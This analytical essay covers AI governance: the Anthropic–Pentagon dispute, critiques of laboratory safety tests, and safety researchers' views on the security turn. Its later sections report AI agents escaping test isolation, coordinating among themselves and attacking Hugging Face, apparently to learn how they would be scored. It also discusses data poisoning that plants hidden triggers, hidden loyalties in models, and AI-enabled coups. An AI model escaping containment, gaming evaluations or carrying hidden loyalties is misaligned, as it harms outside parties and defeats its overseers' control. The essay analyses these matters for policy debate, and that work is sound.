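The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model after delivering it to the military, while Katsas considered what the company trains into a model before delivery, which it can control. But every laboratory trains its models to refuse some requests, so his reasoning could apply to any laboratory whose contract negotiations went badly. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the court to rehear the case, saying that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one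 that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use it in their other work, and other federal agencies may use it too. Anthropic says that the blacklisting has cost it billions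 of dollars in business.

Neither court held that the Pentagon must buy AI on Anthropic's terms. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's position is that an elected government should decide how the military uses its tools, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On this view, commanders also need to know before an operation whether their equipment will work, without having to ask for a company's approval. The department also argued that Anthropic's two limits were unnecessary because law or military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The department said it had no intention of using Claude for either restricted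 purpose.

Anthropic accepted more of this than Trump's post implied. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He was describing what a product could safely do, much as an aircraft maker publishes a maximum speed. That comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where his objection was about reliability, but less well for surveillance, which he would oppose even if Claude were very good at it.

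Some of the Pentagon's critics also dislike companies setting the rules. Khlaaf told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations were making decisions about targeting and safeguards that should be a state's responsibility. Although Brown works for OpenAI, he wrote that people should not have to trust either AI laboratories or intelligence agencies.

The civil-liberties answer to the Pentagon is that "elected government" ought to include Congress and the courts. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive's own lawyers make the first decision about what is lawful, often in secret. Toh and Ayoub argue that large-scale analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, and that automated killing without enough human oversight may violate the laws of war. The department's lawyers might disagree, and people whose records the department had searched would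 rarely find out in time to sue.

A contract can't fill this gap. Normally only the parties can enforce it, so an American whom the military tracked with ChatGPT would have no claim under OpenAI's agreement. The parties can also change it whenever they like. OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened their surveillance clause over a few days in March because employees and the public complained, and they could weaken it just as quickly without telling anyone. A company's own principles are even less dependable, since a new chief executive or a bad year could change them.

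Anthropic's two limits held in the sense that the company never agreed to drop them. But they didn't bind the Pentagon, which bought from other companies. Even if the Pentagon had accepted them, their protection against mass surveillance would have covered only Americans. OpenAI's blanket ban, Meta's licence restriction and Google's pledge were all gone before any government threatened a company.

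## Are the laboratories' safety tests fit for military systems?

A contract can set what the military may do with a model, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable enough to do it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the laboratories' safety tests don't show this either. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft work to a limit on acceptable risk. Nobody has set such a limit for AI, and Khlaaf and West think the companies have instead used their own tests, which only sound like engineering. The two are mostly right about the tests, but their account makes nuclear history look better than it was. The real history helps to answer one of the main objections to their argument.

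### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West take their framework from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. A society's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it is willing to accept. A risk threshold expresses that tolerance as a level above which somebody has to act. Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to kill people, but Starr thought that in a democracy, society, not engineers, should decide how much risk to accept.

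Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from a technology in a given year, while societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Suppose two power stations each have a million neighbours. One kills a neighbour about once a century. The other has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000. Each neighbour's risk is 1 in 100 million a year at both stations, but many people would consider the second station worse. In 1980 a committee that advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed giving such disasters extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 10,000 deaths would count as about 63,000. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, rejected extra weights as double counting if the analyst has already included indirect harms, such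 as those from an evacuation.

Starr believed that autocracies and armies overemphasize societal risk because they want to preserve the regime, whereas democracies consider both societal and individual risk. Khlaaf and West see the American preoccupation with beating China as a shift towards autocratic thinking. This argument is weak, since the NRC's advisers served a democracy and also gave large disasters extra weight.

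Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper bound of about 10<sup>-4</sup> on a person's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant, roughly equal to the everyday risks that people accept. Designers would aim for 10<sup>-8</sup>, which left a wide margin for errors in their estimates. Among a million people, the upper bound allows 100 deaths a year and the target allows one a century.

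Khlaaf and West give the second figure as 0.1 deaths a year per million, which is ten times too high for a risk of 10<sup>-8</sup>. They copied the mismatch from the abstract of Starr's paper. It also appears in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025. Starr probably meant 10<sup>-8</sup>, the figure that Solomon and Nelson recorded the following year. Starr described his target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. The University of Delaware's *Risk Comparisons for Involuntary Risks*, which uses figures from 1980, gives the yearly risk of dying in a flood as 1 in 455,000. A hundredth of that is 2.2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, much closer to 10<sup>-8</sup> than to 10<sup>-7</sup>. The error doesn't affect Khlaaf and West's argument, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the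 target.

In 1983 the NRC adopted a different goal for a trial period, that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. If those accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the limit is 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> a year, 50 times as high as Starr's design target.

Before it set its goals, the NRC held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, and asked the public for comments. This supports Khlaaf and West's claim that nuclear thresholds came from wide deliberation. But Solomon and Nelson reviewed about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus. Some proposals differed by orders of magnitude, although the arguments for them were equally plausible. The United States had also been licensing reactors for years without a numerical goal. According to the NRC history, nobody had a method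 for calculating the safety of the country's main type of reactor until 1975.

Starr is an awkward authority to cite against companies that judge their own risks. By 1981 he was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, and he argued that a utility's wish to protect its investment would often limit risk more strictly than the public's tolerance for danger. He still wanted the NRC to check that utilities kept to that stricter limit, and to set rules for features such as containment buildings, which protect the public but not the plant.

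### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that these groups keep engineers' terms but replace the methods behind them. They object particularly to how three terms are now used.

| Term | Meaning in engineering | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk in a particular use | Whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities |
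| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system meets an existing threshold for a stated use | A way of setting a target for safeguards, or support for a broad claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Trying to get harmful answers out of a model, then adjusting its safeguards |

The most serious complaint is about safety cases. In its framework, Google DeepMind said it would set a "robustness target" based on a safety case. Khlaaf and West reply that this is backwards, because a risk analysis should produce the target and the safety case should then show whether the system meets it. If a company picks the target while arguing that its model is safe, the argument can hardly fail. The model then appears to have passed an engineering test, although no independent party has set the criteria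 for failure.

They also find the companies' claims too vague to test. A promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" means little until someone defines a catastrophe and gives a probability.

The complaint about red-teaming matters less. Words often change meaning between fields, and this does harm only if somebody relies on the wrong meaning. Khlaaf and West worry that the military officials responsible for managing risk will do so. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group assigned to work out how to evaluate language models. It tested general capabilities, and its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This shows that the Pentagon preferred quick trials to its traditional methods, but not that an official mistook a laboratory's safety case for a military one.

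Khlaaf and West also think the new meaning of "safety" made the word easier to dismiss. Right after mocking "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, JD Vance called for reliable power plants, which depend partly on the work of safety engineers.

### A military standard and a laboratory threshold

The Pentagon already has a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, for making equipment acceptably safe. Engineers following it eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk from the rest. Suppose a contractor is building software that examines drone footage and marks vehicles for an officer who chooses targets. The table compares how the 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, would apply to that software with how a laboratory typically applies a capability threshold to the model inside it.

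| Step | MIL-STD-882E | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A particular system and the conditions in which a unit will use it | A general-purpose model |
| Look for | Hazards, such as marking an ambulance as a military truck | Dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a virus |
| Rate | How severe the harm would be and how probable it is | Whether the model has the ability |
| Respond | Design the hazard out if possible, otherwise add safety features, then warnings, then training | Add safeguards, restrict access or delay release |
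| Check | Confirm that the changes reduced the risk | Test the safeguards |
| Accept the remaining risk | An official, who must be more senior if the risk is higher | The company |
| Continue | Track hazards until the system retires | Test again as models change |

A model could mistake ambulances for trucks whether or not it passed the virus test, so a commander can learn very little about the software from the laboratory's result.

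The laboratories can fairly answer that they designed their thresholds for other purposes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates models, describes such policies as a way to keep the risks of developing and deploying advanced models at "an acceptable level". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as defined in California's frontier AI law and systemic risks as defined in the EU's AI Act. A framework with that scope isn't meant to certify targeting software. This is a good defence of the laboratories, but it also means the Pentagon can't use their results in place of its own standard.

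Testing the whole system in realistic conditions can reveal faults that testing the model alone would miss. Khlaaf and West describe an Israeli program that estimated how many civilians were in an area of Gaza from the phones connected to nearby towers. It didn't account for people whose phones were off or children who had none. The program could have counted every connected phone correctly and still been dangerously wrong about how many people were there.

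Errors also build up when one system feeds another. Suppose software transcribes an intercepted call, translates it, identifies the speaker and works out where they are. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time. Khlaaf and West cite reports that Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, even though such models have been notably poor at Arabic.

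### Personal data and poisoned data

Khlaaf and West had already warned about military use of commercial models in *Mind the Gap*, which they wrote in October 2024 with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. They thought debate about hypothetical weapons had drawn attention away from armies' existing use of AI for surveillance and target selection. Companies train commercial models on huge collections of text that include personal information, and they can't reliably stop that information from contributing to military uses. An adversary who obtains such a model may therefore get help finding people.

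Khlaaf, West and Whittaker also warned that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack the forces that use them. When a company trains a model on the open web, the training data includes whatever an enemy has posted there. They concluded that it might be necessary to keep both military AI systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

The warning about attacks has the strongest support from later evidence. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The number hardly changed between the smallest model tested and the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers didn't know whether the result would hold for much bigger models or more harmful behaviour.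 Still, an attacker may not need to control much of the web to affect a model.

The military adaptation of Meta's Llama in China soon supported the warning about adversaries too, although Reuters' report on it did not show that personal data in the model had helped. The better-documented danger to privacy comes from data that an agency gives a model to analyse, such as purchased location records, and removing personal information from the training data would not prevent it.

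### Can anyone calculate the failure rate?

The strongest objection to a numerical threshold is that nobody can yet calculate how often a general-purpose model will fail, because it has no fixed list of tasks and a small change in a prompt can change the answer. Khlaaf and West give safety integrity levels as an example of the kind of number they want. Engineers use these levels for protective systems such as an emergency shutdown, and each level limits how often the system may fail when it is needed.

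If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For that chance to fall below 5 per cent, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*. This gives the number of tests, all without a failure, that would support each level's upper limit with 95 per cent confidence:

| Level | Permitted failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses | Tests without a failure |
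|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 | About 30,000 |

Running three thousand tests is practical for software that labels vehicles. Making the tests resemble war is harder, because the weather, the vehicles and the enemy's disguises keep changing. An enemy who finds one image that fools the software can also use it repeatedly, and the average failure rate is then no longer very useful.

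The objection is convincing against a single safety figure for all of a model's uses. Khlaaf and West don't want such a figure either; they say engineers can assess safety only for a particular use. The objection is less convincing against a threshold for one military task, where the Pentagon can at least collect representative cases and count the model's mistakes.

Nuclear history also suggests how to proceed when failure rates are hard to estimate. Before 1975, American regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and relied on containment and on keeping reactors away from people. MIL-STD-882E makes a similar allowance for software, because engineers can seldom calculate how likely a software function is to fail. Under the standard, engineers consider how much control the software has and how bad the consequences could be, and they design and test it more rigorously as both increase.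 Uncertainty about the vehicle software's failure rate is therefore a reason to give it less control, not to skip the standard. That might mean letting the software suggest places to look but never letting its label alone justify a strike.

The laboratories have a better argument about deliberate misuse. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. A laboratory that tests whether a model could help a terrorist, without giving a probability of an attack, is therefore consistent with the nuclear precedent. However, mistaking an ambulance for a truck is an accident, and the NRC did set limits for accidents.

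Khlaaf and West go too far when they reject human performance as a standard for judging AI. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, which is a good reason not to rely on average error rates. But a commander may have to choose between the software and an exhausted analyst, and would want to know which mislabels more ambulances, which requires measuring both.

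### Safety cases since the critique

Safety researchers have tried to make safety cases more like those used in engineering. AISI set out its plans in August 2024, and later that year its researchers helped write a template for arguing that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. The template divides the main claim into smaller ones and connects each to evidence, such as test results. This addresses the complaint that such arguments have no proper structure, but not the complaint about military use, because the template covers what attackers could do with a model rather than whether a soldier can rely on it.

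*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, comes closer to the critics' position. It defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", the condition that Khlaaf and West say the laboratories dropped. Khlaaf and West had already discussed an earlier proposal that Habli helped to write. They thought it made general safety arguments easier to check but still lacked concrete thresholds and left the decision about acceptable risk to "AI advisors".

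The laboratories' own safety rules have become harder to dismiss as show. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during a test of its hacking ability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause delayed an important project, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop and was rewriting the rules at the same time.

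Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, then announced that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety regulation. This partly answers the objection that companies decide how much risk everybody else must accept, since elected legislators would have a say. But OpenAI asked for "capability-based" rules, and Khlaaf and West's main technical complaint is that testing a system's capabilities is no substitute for testing the system in use.

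A law could go further and require a company to present a safety case before it trains a frontier model. Officials could then stop a dangerous project before the company had spent much on it. But nobody would know at that stage which military units might use the model or for what. The Pentagon would still need a separate safety case for each use, and before testing began, an accountable official would have to decide how many mistakes were acceptable.

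## How do safety researchers judge the turn to security?

Critics often blame AI safety researchers for the turn to security, because the researchers spent years warning governments that advanced AI could kill people on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. The researchers themselves disagree about the turn. Some endorse it, and some reluctantly accept it because it lets safety work continue under politicians who dislike the word "safety". Others think it makes a catastrophe more likely, or fear, as civil-liberties groups do, that it will give a few people too much power. The table shows how each group of researchers responds to the critics' three charges.

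| Position | Bias, labour and consumer harms fell out | Secrecy and surveillance grew | Laboratories became military suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the turn | Takes job losses seriously, mostly ignores bias | Wants more checks on chips and users | Denies that this is wrong |
| Accepts it as a tactic | Concedes that bias was dropped, doesn't contest it | Leaves it unanswered | Leaves it unanswered |
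| Opposes it on safety grounds | Leaves it unanswered | Concedes it | Shares part of the worry |
| Fears concentrated power | Leaves it mostly unanswered | Concedes it | Concedes the danger, but would allow military use within limits |

These positions overlap, and some people have moved between them. None of them offers much to a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

### The case for a national-security lens

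In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat AI as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can be useful but can also kill on a vast scale. Part of their case is that AI could help terrorists. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group might do far worse with a model to guide it through designing and spreading a pathogen. Defenders would struggle to keep up, because cures take a long time to develop and many power and water systems run old software that operators can't easily take offline to repair.

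The rest of the case is about rival states. Suppose one country seems close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, because they are in danger if the country loses control of the system, and also if it keeps control and uses the system against them. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They say the great powers are already in this situation, and they deny recommending attacks.

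Hendrycks and colleagues intend this strategy to slow the race, which critics of the security turn seldom mention. If every government expects sabotage, they all have little reason to rush and some reason to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site, that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would respond before it was finished.

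Their idea of security is also broader than the one the Center for AI Policy worried about in February 2025, because it includes losing control of a system without any enemy interference. They recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the original Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than 10 per cent. Khlaaf and West want the sort of threshold for AI that Compton set, although he chose his without consulting the public.

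Hendrycks and colleagues go further on labour than the critics might expect. They doubt that retraining can keep pace with automation, and suggest taxing AI services and paying out rebates. They would also give each citizen control of a share of the country's computing power, which people could withhold much as workers can now withhold their labour. But they discuss these ideas under "political stability", so the unemployed appear mainly as a risk to the state.

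Safety researchers mostly treat protections against discrimination as an obstacle to security. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest revising the legal limits on background checks, which exist partly to prevent discrimination, so that AI companies can vet staff more thoroughly. They also want companies to receive information about workers whom other laboratories fired as serious security risks. A Chinese-born engineer could reasonably worry about both proposals. But in the same strategy, they oppose removing Chinese researchers en masse and call for easier immigration for AI scientists.

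They don't object to supplying AI to the military. They want armed forces to adopt it for drones, hacking and command, with a person approving the most serious or escalatory attacks. They think requiring approval for every smaller engagement may matter less. Leicht points out that Wang's company, Scale AI, had recently won a major defence contract. Wang stood to gain if governments accepted the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

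Other researchers doubt that the deterrence would work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it would slow progress in AI without permanently stopping it, and that the threats could lead to a military conflict. If companies made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be much less stable. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They advise laboratories to protect their models against terrorists and disloyal staff, but consider it unrealistic and risky to try to keep out the most capable states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written about the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

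### Accepting the label to save the work

The tactical argument is that a safety institute with the wrong name is better than no institute. Few of its adherents have set it out at length, but the Center for AI Policy came close in the week Britain renamed its institute. It objected strongly to leaving out failures that have no perpetrator, but said American policymakers could copy the new name if they liked, as long as the American institute kept covering both misuse and technical faults. It observed that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for safety and security, so a country can evidently work on both without distinguishing them. Brad Carson made a similar judgement that June when he welcomed CAISI as the old mission under a new name.

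The tactic has a drawback, mostly for other people. The Center for AI Policy thought that some people took "AI safety" to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in America. It also treated the value of work on bias as open to debate. The ethicists are right that a safety group that wants Republican support has an obvious reason to drop such subjects.

Britain's institute survived the change of government in July 2024 under its original name, so it hardly needed the "security" label at first. After the renaming, it also survived the abolition of DSIT in 2026. That fits the tactical argument that the label protects the institutes, but it is weak evidence, because Andy Burnham, who abolished the department, took over from a prime minister of his own party.

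The American case is more favourable, since the institute had seemed likely to close before it became CAISI. But Lutnick, the commerce secretary, already admired NIST's work on AI, so he might have kept the institute anyway. Leicht's essay *Locked Down* (August 2026) mentions CAISI's "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed" and draws a different lesson, that officials in a crisis eventually call on a civilian agency that is good at its job. Competence and the label may both have helped, and their effects are hard to separate.

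What the institutes kept is a better test than whether they survived:

| Subject | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept, with new grants for alignment research | Absent from the duties Lutnick listed; NIST later planned a group on containing AI agents |
| Bias | Gone from the public work before the new name | Removed from the consortium's research agreement |
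| Early access to models | Lost for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Kept under voluntary arrangements |

Safety researchers therefore recovered most of what they cared about, while fairness researchers did not. Presenting safety work as security doesn't fully explain the difference, since Trump's campaign against diversity programmes would have hurt work on bias anyway.

The last row shows a drawback that safety researchers did not expect. Scientists in allied countries can share the results of safety research fairly freely, but governments like to see anything with military value first. The White House reportedly made requests in September 2026 that would give American officials access to new models before the British institute, which fits this pattern. Britain had called the institute's subject national security, and that made it easier for another country to treat it that way.

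Opponents of regulation can also use the language of security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examined what large AI companies told the White House when it sought advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, argued that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. If safety groups persuade a senator that AI is a strategic technology, the senator may conclude that it needs strict testing, or that nothing should slow it down.

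### Why some think the turn is dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions to supporters of a race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that, if both are true, racing is a terrible idea.

Safety researchers first raise the risk of war. If superintelligence would let America defeat any rival, China has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. America could avoid this risk if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing. America could try to hide the project, but it would need too much energy and equipment to conceal. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither country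 would risk stopping for safety.

Even if America gets past that danger, its lead will be decisive only if the system improves too quickly for any other country to catch up. Katzke and Futerman argue that engineers would then have the least time to learn to control it. If they did control it, the company, project leader or security agency in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as America had over China. The people running the race would also have to build the system quickly and in secret, without public input, so a victory for democracy over China might end democracy in America.

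A government might accept all this and still race, because it fears that its rival will. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about its own survival, it builds the system, even though doing so risks human extinction.

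They answer that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with scores. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one in nine.

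That threshold is low, but it depends on the scores. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, each side has to think the other is more likely than not to hold back. Katzke and Futerman say their argument works even if the preference for restraint is mild. Cooperation is still possible in that case, but it depends much more on whether each country can check what the other is doing. They are fairly hopeful that countries can do this, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI.

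Katzke and Futerman disagree with *Superintelligence Strategy* less than the two papers' titles suggest. Both papers oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues thank Katzke for contributing to their draft. They differ mainly in that Hendrycks and colleagues would rely first on threats, while Katzke and Futerman would rely first on a verified agreement. Katzke and Futerman also reason from national security throughout, so an ethicist who quotes them against the security framing is using an argument that accepts that framing. They support the charge about secrecy but don't discuss everyday discrimination.

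Anton Leicht objected to the framing itself in March 2025, arguing that once officials treat AI policy as secret, they can dismiss outside experts for not knowing the facts and make decisions about risk out of public view. He also thought the change would be very hard to undo, since companies would depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon would protect its budget. Some of his objections were commercial, such as the danger of driving away the private investors who had put America ahead. He also warned that competitors have more reason to cut corners on safety when a commercial competition becomes a military one.

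At that time he thought campaigners could still prevent the change. By August 2026 he expected it to happen and called his outlook "optimistic fatalism". In the meantime the administration had stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, its programme for selected partners, and had told OpenAI to delay a series of models. Leicht notes that no law gave officials these powers. The companies complied partly because they feared something worse and partly because they were getting worried about their own products.

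He expects control to grow more through delay than through outright bans. A recent executive order has the NSA decide which models concern national security and gives the government about four weeks with a model before release. An official who finds something alarming could delay the release without forbidding it, by running the tests slowly and taking longer to return the company's calls. The government also plans to keep secret which models it has designated, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a careful test from a political one.

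This is a prediction, and Leicht supports it more with examples than with proof, though his examples are better than they were in 2025. He doesn't deny the danger. He thinks there is a good case for treating some AI as a security matter, and mainly wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent testers to keep part of the power. He admits he would tolerate much more misuse in exchange for wider access to the best models, which many other safety researchers would not.

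### Who might seize power

A leader who attempts a coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 report, that AI could remove this protection by doing the helpers' work. They describe three routes. A head of state might replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a laboratory might build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group might keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup. Davidson used to work at the British institute, so he is unlikely to be hostile to government testing.

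*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a version of the last route in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their firm's next system. Nobody checks what they do, and they start using it to gain power for themselves. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover this.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how the public could lose power without a coup. A government can't mistreat the public too badly, because its police and soldiers come from that public and may disobey or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Better surveillance would also help a state break up protests before they grew large enough to worry officials.

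Civil-liberties groups would recognise much of this, but they have different priorities. The American Civil Liberties Union worries about the traveller who is wrongly on a watchlist today, while the coup researchers worry about a rare event that could end democratic government. So the coup researchers, like other safety researchers, tend to rank harms by severity, and they give little attention to one person's unjust treatment. The two groups still agree on much in practice. The coup report recommends that outsiders audit models and that military systems obey the law and come from several suppliers, so that no one person can command enough of them to take over.

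These recommendations are directly relevant to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". If an AI system is going to do a soldier's job, the coup researchers want it to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should. A model with "minimal refusal rates", the phrase in the disputed OpenAI document, could be dangerous because it might not refuse them. The researchers don't oppose selling AI to armies, but they share the critics' concern about the terms of the sale.

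Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*, published shortly before Anthropic's February 2026 deadline, came closer to the usual civil-liberties case. It warned that a company that accepted the clause might enable mass surveillance. It noted that, according to the New York Times, the Department of Homeland Security had recently subpoenaed Google, Reddit, Meta and Discord for information about users who had criticised the immigration authorities. Transformer concluded that companies had to defend civil liberties themselves because other checks on government were failing.

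Transformer's call for AI executives to stand up to the government was reasonable that week, but it is a poor long-term plan. OpenAI signed within days, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which those same executives plot against the government.

### Did the break-ins of 2026 settle the argument?

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Anthropic's models also launched attacks from inside a test environment at the British institute. Nobody had told the agents in either case to break into anything.

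These incidents weaken one of the critics' arguments. Gebru and her co-authors called the dangers in the 2023 pause letter hypothetical, and Khlaaf complained that the laboratories' forecasts had little evidence behind them. Human extinction through loss of control is still hypothetical, but agents have now escaped tests and attacked outsiders.

The case for a security response is that the next attacks could be worse and harder to contain. Leicht argues that the first accidents happened at fairly careful organisations only because those organisations had the most capable models. Less careful developers, and people with bad intentions, will get similar models in time. He doubts that any government will tolerate this, particularly when users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2025 that a capable agent that escaped control might hack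 and steal as North Korea does.

But there was no enemy in either incident. Hugging Face had a security problem because an intruder was attacking it, while OpenAI had a safety problem because a system it was testing did something harmful that nobody intended. The Center for AI Policy had feared that the renamed British institute would neglect this kind of failure. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a plain engineering precaution for systems that do their own AI research, which is to cut them off from outside networks.

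The critics answer that these were failures of company practice. OpenAI ran a dangerous test in an environment that failed to contain it, and a regulator could respond as it would to a leak at a chemical plant, by inspecting the site, making the company report accidents, fining it and letting the victims sue. None of this requires an intelligence agency. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, examined what had happened at OpenAI, and the public learned a lot from METR because it published its findings. Leicht thinks many safety researchers would have been much less comfortable if an overconfident intelligence agency had examined it instead.

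This answer is persuasive about OpenAI, but "company practice" can't explain the attacks from the British institute. The institute is a public body with no product to sell, its staff specialise in these dangers, and agents still got out. Commercial haste may make such accidents more common, but it is not the only cause. An ordinary regulator would need staff who know how to contain agents better than the institute did, and authority over government laboratories as well as private ones.

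It would also need powers that no regulator had in July 2026. The FTC can investigate harm to consumers, but nobody in Washington was responsible for approving a hacking test before a laboratory ran it. The security measures don't cover such tests either. Export controls restrict who may use a finished model, and the NSA's role begins when a company is preparing to release one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so neither measure would have stopped them.

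## What would the critics put in its place?

Most critics want legislation. Ministers narrowed the British institute's work with a press release, but they would need Parliament's approval to weaken a statute. The most detailed British plan comes from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. American proposals are more piecemeal, and most would limit the government's own use of AI.

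### The rights committee's bill

The committee opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026.

On discrimination, witnesses described AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee traced such results to how companies build and use systems as well as to biased training data, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, so cleaning the data would not be enough. On privacy, the committee worried that AI can combine several datasets to identify people in supposedly anonymous records. However, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, told the committee that it did not think the problems were "insurmountable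 under the current legislation". On remedies, the committee found that people often can't challenge a decision about them because they don't know that AI helped to make it.

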